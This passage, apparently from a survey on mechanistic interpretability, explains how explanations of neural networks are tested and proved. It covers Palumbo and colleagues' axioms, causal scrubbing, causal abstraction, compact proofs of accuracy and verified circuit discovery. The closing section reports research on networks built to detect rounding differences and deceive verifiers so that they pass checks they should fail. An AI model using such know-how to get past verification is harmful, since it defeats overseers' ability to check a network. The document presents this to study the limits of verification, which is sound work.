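Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses over at most five variables, and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or". For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable because it is true when x₀ is true and the other two are false. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

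Their explanation has three steps:

1. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses and stores each clause at the position of its second variable.
2. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. Five variables have 32 possible assignments.
3. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active.

After the first step, α compares the activations at each clause's position with a typical vector for every possible clause and picks the clause whose vector is most similar. After the second step, it labels a neuron "true" if its activation is at least 0.5.

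The researchers wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is satisfied by any assignment on a short list. The other version uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions such as "satisfied by this assignment but not by that one". The table gives ε as an upper 95% confidence limit:

| Axiom | Step 1 | Step 2, simple | Step 2, trees | Step 3, simple | Step 3, trees |
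|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The simple version describes the neurons less accurately than the trees do but predicts the model's answers better. A researcher who compared only outputs would have chosen the simple version, even though it is more often wrong about the internal steps. The error rates for the second step look high partly because a formula counts as an error if the explanation is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

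The test found no mismatches in 80,000 formulas. The 0.004% comes from the rule of three, by which the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 80,000. This result depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order has to match, ε rises to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer, but the rise in ε shows how much a result can depend on the choice of α.

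The choice of γ also matters. Palumbo and colleagues chose a γ that maps "true" back to an activation of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps changed the model's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the simple version. The symbol "true" therefore covers activations with different effects on the output.

### Modular addition again

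Palumbo and colleagues also tested the clock explanation of the modular addition network. The explanation has three steps: encoding the numbers as sines and cosines, adding the angles and choosing the answer. In this test, α and γ are linear maps fitted to the network's activations.

Two computed real numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the axioms need a looser definition of equality. Rounding was enough for the first step, but for the second, the explanation never matched the network even after rounding to one decimal place, which gives ε = 1. Palumbo and colleagues therefore counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that follows, in both the network and the explanation. Under this definition, the explanation matched the network on every pair they tested, and the upper limit for ε was 0.0335%.

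The drawback is that the test of the second step is now largely a test of behaviour. It shows that the computed values lead to the right answers, but not that they are the sines and cosines in the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of equality limits what the first two axioms can establish about internal states.

The remaining 0.0335% is only sampling uncertainty. It is the limit that comes from testing about 8,900 pairs without a failure, roughly the 70% of pairs that Nanda and colleagues had kept out of training. Testing the other 30% as well would have given an exact answer for the whole domain instead of a probability.

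### How errors accumulate

Component equivalence at every step does not make the whole explanation reliable, because an error rate of ε per step can add up to as much as iε after i steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 5% each, this limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The explanation could fail on every input if each step failed on a different twentieth of them. If the errors were independent, it would fail on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a limit for the replaceability axioms only under strong extra assumptions, including that every step of the network is invertible.

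They demonstrated the problem by damaging the first step of their satisfiability explanation, replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Component equivalence for the later steps stayed at 18.2% and 0.43%, because that test takes its input from the network, which the damage doesn't affect. The damage did affect the prefix tests, whose error rate for the final answer, using the trees, rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

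Errors can also shrink from one step to the next. The trees mispredict at least one neuron on up to 18.2% of formulas but give the wrong final answer on only about 1%, because one active neuron is enough for an answer of "satisfiable". Finding out how errors combine requires running the steps in sequence.

With inclusion, by contrast, an explanation is sound if each of its steps is sound, however many steps it has, as in program analysis. But imprecision accumulates, and over many layers the set of allowed outputs can grow until it excludes nothing of interest.

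The axioms also work poorly for redundant parts that operate in parallel, such as two heads joined by OR, because replacing either one alone has no effect. Palumbo and colleagues drafted a stronger axiom that replaces any set of parts at once, but it has no efficient test in its present form.

They outlined how the method would apply to the IOI circuit but did not carry out the tests, because the explanation published by Wang and colleagues is not specific enough. It doesn't state how the model combines signals from heads that do the same job, or settle whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name or its position. Until someone fills in these details, there are no intermediate values to compare.

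### Causal scrubbing

Other methods test explanations by intervening on the network. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, starts from a hypothesis that pairs parts of a network with steps of a simpler computation. If the hypothesis is right, replacing an activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis should not change the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. When the input is even, swapping in the component's activation from another even input should leave the output unchanged. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can be replaced with ones from any input.

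The method makes as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. Redwood Research then measures how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale where the intact model scores 100% and random labels score 0%. They tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% when the hypothesis specified how the first two heads do their job, and 72% when it specified this for all three. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was partly wrong.

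In a test on a two-layer model, the simplest form of the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. Allowing the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other changes, raised this to 86%.

An explanation can get a high causal scrubbing score and still be unsound. The score is an average over a dataset, so it can hide rare failures. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, because both permit the same swaps. And an explanation can score well because it omits something. For example, if an explanation of IOI leaves out the negative name movers, causal scrubbing can scramble their signal, which counts against the right answer. This can raise performance and hide other omissions.

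### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as making the corresponding change to that part.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small algorithm for IOI as an example. Its one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", or ABAB, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to". The algorithm answers A in the first case and B in the second. To test it, one runs the network on the ABBA prompt but replaces the part that corresponds to the variable with the same part from a run on some ABAB prompt. When the algorithm's variable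 is changed in the same way, it answers "John", and the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the two agree.

This measure compares only outputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that neither it nor causal scrubbing directly checks whether the network's internal values are the ones in the explanation. They discuss an example from Scheurer and colleagues in which a network computes 1/x at a step where the explanation has x. If x is always positive, two inputs have the same x exactly when they have the same 1/x, so no permitted swap changes the output, and both methods rate the false explanation as perfect.

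Palumbo and colleagues' axioms detect the error if α and γ must be linear, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points. If any function is allowed, α can compute 1/v for each value v. The false explanation then passes again, because the translation between network and explanation does part of the computation.

### Translations that fit anything

Sutter and colleagues proved that this loophole has almost no limit. If the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

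- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm solve the same task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and set the activations to values that produce that output.

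Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. With a flexible translation, in this case a multi-layer neural network, the IOI algorithm fitted untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters at 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear translations came close to a perfect fit only for a fully trained model.

A causal abstraction claim holds if a suitable translation exists, so allowing more kinds of translation makes the claim easier to satisfy. If the class of translations is broad enough, the claim rules out no more than "any output is possible" does. Researchers can avoid this by fixing a narrow class in advance, but that adds an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear translations tracked the model's own ability during training. This made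 linear translations attractive to them, but they could not formally justify the preference. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on inputs that differ systematically from the training data can therefore expose some translations that do the task themselves, but it can't establish that a translation works on every input in the domain.

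### Are guarantees the right standard?

One can object that explanations are not the kind of thing that should come with guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare interpretability to the natural sciences, where, following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Researchers must instead choose between explanations by their virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three of these the most important:

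- Simplicity, for which they discuss several measures, such as the length of the explanation's description.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation assigns to data nobody had when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

Their best example of a sound but poor explanation is the full record of a network's computation on an input, including every multiplication. The record is accurate, precise and testable, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. It is sound about the network's behaviour and every internal step, but it is as complicated as the network, yields no new predictions and treats each input separately. Geiger and colleagues also start from the observation that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, and that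 this has not made networks intelligible.

Redwood Research also distinguishes explanations from proofs, because a further argument can always overturn an explanation of a network, whereas a proof settles a question for good. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size and that he did not expect anyone to. He concluded that researchers should judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

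The example of the full record shows that soundness is not enough for a good explanation, but it doesn't show that soundness is the wrong goal. Virtues such as simplicity and fruitfulness help a researcher choose between explanations, while soundness determines what anyone may conclude from the chosen one. A simple and fruitful explanation that is wrong about one input in a thousand can't rule out a bad output.

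Popper's argument is also weaker here than in physics. Observation can't prove a law of nature because nobody can observe every case. But a network is a mathematical object with known weights, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves emphasise, and we can check every case on a small enough domain. For larger domains, the difficulty is the amount of computation.

Shlegeris's objection is harder to answer because it rests on what researchers have achieved so far, but it applies mainly to explanations that aim to capture everything a model does. A sound explanation can be much coarser. For example, "The model outputs one of the two names in the prompt" leaves out nearly everything about the mechanism, but if it were sound, it would still rule out every other output. Performance on practical tasks can show that a method is useful, but it is also an average over the cases someone tried.

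The objection does show that soundness alone isn't enough. "Any output is possible" is sound and as simple as an explanation can be, but it has no precision, while the full record is sound and perfectly precise but not simple. A useful sound explanation has to lie somewhere between the two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four approaches under their own framework and single out compact proofs as promising. This method combines soundness with precision and simplicity by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The explanation counts as better the higher the bound and the less computation the proof takes.

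## Explanations backed by proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed compact proofs for small transformers that they had reverse-engineered themselves.

### The theorem and the verifier

Each theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its correct answer, M(t) is the network's output and f scores that output. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely. The left-hand side is then the network's accuracy over the whole domain. The proof has two parts:

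- A computation C takes the network's weights and returns a number.
- A mathematical argument Q establishes that, for every network M′ of the same design, C(M′) is no higher than the accuracy of M′.

Running C on the actual network gives b. The argument Q works for every network of that design, so a proof's length is essentially the number of operations it takes to run C.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) use a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must be valid whatever the explanation contains. Otherwise, someone could get a bound of 100% just by stating in the explanation that the accuracy is 100%. If the verifier is sound, a false explanation can lead to a low bound, but the bound will still be valid.

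Two verifiers can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without using an explanation. One always returns 0, which is sound but useless. The other returns the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but this is impossible for any realistic set of inputs. A good explanation should allow a verifier to prove a bound above 0 with less computation than running every input.

### Pessimal ablation

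The usual forms of ablation test an explanation by giving the unexplained parts of the network particular substitute values, but a proof has to hold for whatever values those parts take. Gross and colleagues therefore use pessimal ablation, which gives those parts the values that most reduce the network's performance.

Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 3 logits ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the unexplained parts can change this lead by anything from −1 to 2, the right answer stays ahead even in the worst case, and the proof counts the input as correct. If they can change it by anything from −4 to 2, the proof can't count the input as correct, even if the actual change on that input is 1.

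In program analysis terms, the proof over-approximates the values of the unexplained parts, so it under-approximates the set of inputs the network answers correctly. The network answers every input in this smaller set correctly. Whether it answers the others correctly is unknown, and the bound treats them as wrong.

Finding the exact worst case can take as long as running every input, so shorter proofs settle for something worse than the worst case. Gross and colleagues give the example of a sum of two functions that share a variable:

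min over x, y, z of [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min over x, y of f(x, y) + min over y, z of g(y, z).

If each variable has 64 possible values, computing the left-hand side directly means checking 262,144 combinations, while the right-hand side needs only 8,192. But the two minima on the right may use different values of y, which can make the bound too low. For example, let each variable be 0 or 1, with f = 10y + x and g = z − 10y. The true minimum of the sum is 0. The minimum of f is 0, at y = 0, and the minimum of g is −10, at y = 1, so the bound is −10. Interval analysis lost precision on the network relu(x) + relu(−x) in the same way, because it did not account for both terms depending on the same x.

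When f varies much more with y than with x, we can recover most of the loss by averaging f over x and adding this average to g before taking the minimum. Here the average is 10y + 0.5. Adding it to g cancels the terms in y, so the minimum is 0.5. The difference between f and its average is never below −0.5, so the new bound is 0, which is exact. An explanation supplies this kind of knowledge about which quantities vary with which inputs.

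### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Training used less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the number in the last position, where the model gives its answer.

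The brute-force proof does not use this explanation and runs the model on every input. A "cubic" proof checks only about 64³ cases, because the head outputs a weighted average. For example, to cover the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7, it checks simpler sequences that also end in 7 and have 50 as their largest number, but contain at most one other number, such as 12 or 30. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original sequence. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers.

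"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking all those cases. They group the numbers that are well below the largest one and assign the group the worst effect any member could have. If a smaller number comes too close to the largest, they count the sequence as wrong.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, averaged over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
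| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The saving grows with input length. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

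Anyone who only wants to know a model's accuracy could sample instead. A model that is right 99.92% of the time makes about eight errors on 10,000 random inputs, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%. That is much higher than the cubic proof's bound of 95.3%. However, a sample supports a claim only about the distribution it came from. The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy within each group, so they also give a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs.

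Gross and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. For each proof, they counted the free parameters that it has to fill in by calculation, as a measure of how much of the model it leaves unexplained. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among sub-cubic proofs that simplify the attention scores to a single pattern, the bound was higher for models that fit the pattern more closely. But across all the proofs, those that used more of the explanation gave worse bounds, because a shorter description of a model usually discards more of it. A low bound can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or merely that it is very compressed.

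A high bound doesn't prove that the explanation is the true mechanism either. The theorem is only about accuracy, and brute force proves the best possible bound without any explanation. When a short proof gives a high bound, the simplifications it relies on must be nearly right for that model. This is good evidence for the parts of the explanation that justify those simplifications, but a different account of the mechanism would give the same bound if it justified the same simplifications.

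### How small errors compound

The last row of the table comes from a proof that has to combine several small errors without knowing how they interact. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Almost all of the product is one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, and the rest looks like noise. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is too small to matter.

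Measuring the 1.85 directly requires multiplying out the matrices. The shortest proofs have to avoid that step, so they must bound the noise from less information. Two of the bounds below use singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. Another uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| How the proof bounds the noise | Largest change it must allow for |
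|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out and use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Combine the matrices' largest row differences step by step | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 |

With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the noise reverses the order of two numbers up to six apart. With a bound of 2,732, it can't rule out a reversal of any two numbers, because even the difference between 0 and 63 amounts to only about 440. The proof then guarantees almost nothing about accuracy.

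All these bounds are correct, but the loose ones assume that each matrix amplifies the error in the previous matrix's output as much as possible. In the real product the errors mostly don't compound this way, but the proof doesn't include the reason.

Depth makes this worse. If a proof had to allow for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers tripling an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to 531. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a real network don't compound from layer to layer. If they are right, worst-case proofs for large models may remain either very long or too loose to be informative, even when the explanations behind them are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledged in 2025 that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

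### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical case. They cite work on heuristic arguments by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, whose *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) proposes treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose an output contains 1,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10, because the errors could all have the same sign. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.32. A heuristic argument would use the smaller figure unless someone found a pattern in the signs.

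This would solve the problem of compounding noise, but the result would not be sound. If training has produced a pattern that nobody has noticed, the real total could be 10. The result also has no stated error rate, as a statistical certificate would, because the independence is an assumption about fixed weights and doesn't come from random sampling.

The relaxation is still a proposal for compact proofs. Gross and colleagues left it to future work in 2024, and later work on group operations and modular addition also relies on guaranteed bounds. In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues listed probabilistic and statistical guarantees for circuits as directions for future research.

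### Group operations and modular addition

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to two competing explanations of networks with one hidden layer that learn the operation of a group. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and whose combinations can always be undone. Their main example is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output x ⋆ y, the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both.

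Two earlier teams had examined such networks and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had overlooked. The weights contain a small set of vectors, and each rearrangement of the five objects only swaps these vectors among themselves. As a result, the logit of a candidate answer z depends almost entirely on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. That combination leaves all five objects in place only when z is the right answer.

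The verifier uses the explanation as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network in which the pattern holds exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads the others in that network. The lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so there is no need to work it out for each pair.
3. It bounds the difference between the logits of the real network and those of the idealised one.
4. It counts a pair as correct if this difference is too small to cancel the lead.

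The proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the bound may be too loose. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. This suggests that those explanations leave out something important, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

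According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the clock explanation of modular addition describes the form of the logits but not how the MLP computes them. Later work on the pizza algorithm described the MLP by listing its results on every input, but such a lookup table compresses nothing. The 2024 paper instead explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration. The sum over neurons approximates an integral, much as the total area of many thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Wu and colleagues report that this insight makes it possible to bound the model's error in linear time. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* also cautions that establishing that a model uses one algorithm and not another takes much more validation.

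### Checking a circuit over a region

Hadad and colleagues prove statements about circuits instead of accuracy. They look for circuits whose output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's, and they define two versions of this requirement:

- A circuit is input-robust if it matches the network on every input in a continuous region, with fixed values, such as zero, for everything outside the circuit.
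- A circuit is patching-robust if it matches the network on certain chosen inputs, for all the outside activations that the network can produce on a continuous region.

Existing verifiers take a single network, a range of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and search the range for an input that produces an unsafe output. To compare a circuit with a network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the result counts as unsafe if their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives the chosen input while the full network receives a varying one, and extra connections copy the full network's activations into the components outside the circuit. If the verifier proves that no unsafe output exists, the circuit has the robustness property being checked throughout the range.

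The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. The ordinary version keeps a removal if the smaller circuit still matches the network on three sample images. The verified version keeps it only if the verifier proves that they match throughout a small region around each image. The table compares the two versions for input-robustness. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles, GTSRB traffic signs, and TaxiNet runways.

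| Data | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time in seconds, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 / 991 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 / 612 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 |

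All the verified circuits are guaranteed to hold across the region because the verifier checked each removal. The sampled circuits often fail, even though they are only slightly smaller. On MNIST, a verified circuit contains on average about four neurons that the sampled circuit for the same images lacks.

The regions are very small. In the CIFAR-10 test, each pixel value can change by at most 0.015, and in the traffic sign test by at most 0.001. Each circuit is verified only around three images from one class, so the guarantee does not extend to images outside those regions. The circuits quickly become less informative as the regions widen. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit.

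The guarantee also depends on what counts as a match. For the three classification tasks, the main test compares only the logit of the correct class and allows a difference of 2, or 5 for traffic signs. A verified circuit could pass this test and still predict a different class, because the other logits are unrestricted. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test on MNIST that limits the difference in every logit to 4. Under that test, the verified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons, and only 6% of the sampled circuits stayed within the limit across the region.

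The results for patching-robustness look similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held for all the outside activations in the region, while all the verified circuits did. For CIFAR-10, this comparison excludes the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The outside activations come from slightly altered versions of the same image, so they still carry almost all the information about it. In this respect, the requirement is much weaker than resample ablation with unrelated inputs. In an experiment that required both kinds of robustness, the search removed every component in one case, because even an empty circuit met the condition. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case.

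Applying the method to a circuit like the one for IOI would raise two further difficulties. First, the MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million, and transformers remain hard for current verifiers. Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so some checks will take too long on any hardware. Second, a small region around an image consists of other plausible images, but prompts have no equivalent region because text changes by whole tokens. Most points between the internal representations of "Mary" and "Anna", for example, correspond to no text.

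### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes their test, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades and illustrate them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network combines all six components with XOR. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components also equals x₂ on every input.

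| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Each example fails the requirement in the next row. The full set is not locally minimal because removing v₆ has no effect. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is not subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so they can be removed together but not individually. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, but it is twice as large as {v₁} and shares no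 components with it. So even proving that a circuit is subset-minimal doesn't justify calling it "the circuit".

Higher grades of minimality require more checks, and each check can take a verifier up to 45 seconds. For a network with 72 filters, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to 2,628, because removing one component may make it possible to remove another. Finding a subset-minimal circuit can require testing every combination of the remaining components, unless the test for faithfulness is monotonic.

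### Why monotonicity matters

A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, because {v₁} passes but {v₁, v₂} does not. The usual test for the IOI circuit is not monotonic either. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the mean logit difference, the naive circuit of 13 heads passes and the 26-head circuit that contains it fails.

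With a monotonic test, one pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the search ends with circuit C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes.
2. Take a component c that is in C but not in C′. The search must have tried to remove c at some point and found that the remaining circuit failed.
3. That remaining circuit contained all of C′, because the search only ever removes components and everything in C′ survived to the end.
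4. Since C′ passes and the test is monotonic, the remaining circuit should have passed too, which contradicts step 2.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test for input-robustness and patching-robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the outside activations must contain the region of inputs. The network's activations must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if two inputs each produce activations in a different part of the network, a single input in the region can produce both sets of activations.

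The second condition is hard to meet. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) violates it on the range from −1 to 1, because each neuron can output 1 but no input makes both do so. Such correlations are common in networks, since all components depend on the same input. In their experiment on minimality, Hadad and colleagues chose regions that meet the first condition, but they do not report checking the second. Unless the second condition also holds, the theorem does not guarantee that the verified circuits are subset-minimal, though they are still robust.

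Monotonicity also helps to find the smallest possible circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network makes the test fail. If the test is monotonic, every circuit that passes contains at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is a smallest possible circuit. For example, if either component A or component B alone is enough for a task, the only minimal blocking set is {A, B}, so a circuit needs just one of them. If the task requires both, {A} and {B} are each blocking sets, so the circuit needs both.

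Listing all blocking sets is impractical, so Hadad and colleagues searched only for those with up to three components. For the MNIST network, that still means up to 6,579 candidates per image. An incomplete list gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the ordinary one-pass search found a circuit whose size matched this bound. If the test is monotonic, this proves that no smaller circuit passes.

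### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Proofs about networks usually treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The order of operations therefore matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

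Rounding affects a compact proof in two places. The computer that calculates the bound b rounds its results, so b may differ from its exact value by up to ε. The network itself also runs with rounding, so its accuracy may differ from that of the ideal real-number network by up to ε′. According to Gross and colleagues, the guarantee for the network as it runs is therefore b − ε − ε′. They expect that existing methods can bound both errors but left this to future work. Wu and colleagues also set rounding aside. Since both papers declare the omission, their theorems are soundy as claims about a deployed network.

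Szász and colleagues showed that this omission can be serious. They distinguish bounds on a network's exact real-number output from bounds on the output a deployed machine computes. A verifier can be sound for the first but not the second. For the sum above, a verifier could correctly report an exact result of 1 while the machine running the network produces 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect differences in the order or precision of operations and change their behaviour in response. With these networks, they misled every verifier they tested.

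They designed those networks to deceive verifiers. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a tolerance of 2 logits, so they are unlikely to invalidate many of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues verified. The danger is greater when the network's supplier wants it to pass a check it should fail. A verifier could guard against this by proving its bounds for the exact sequence of operations that the deployed machine performs. But Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation, and some machines change the order of operations from one run to the next.
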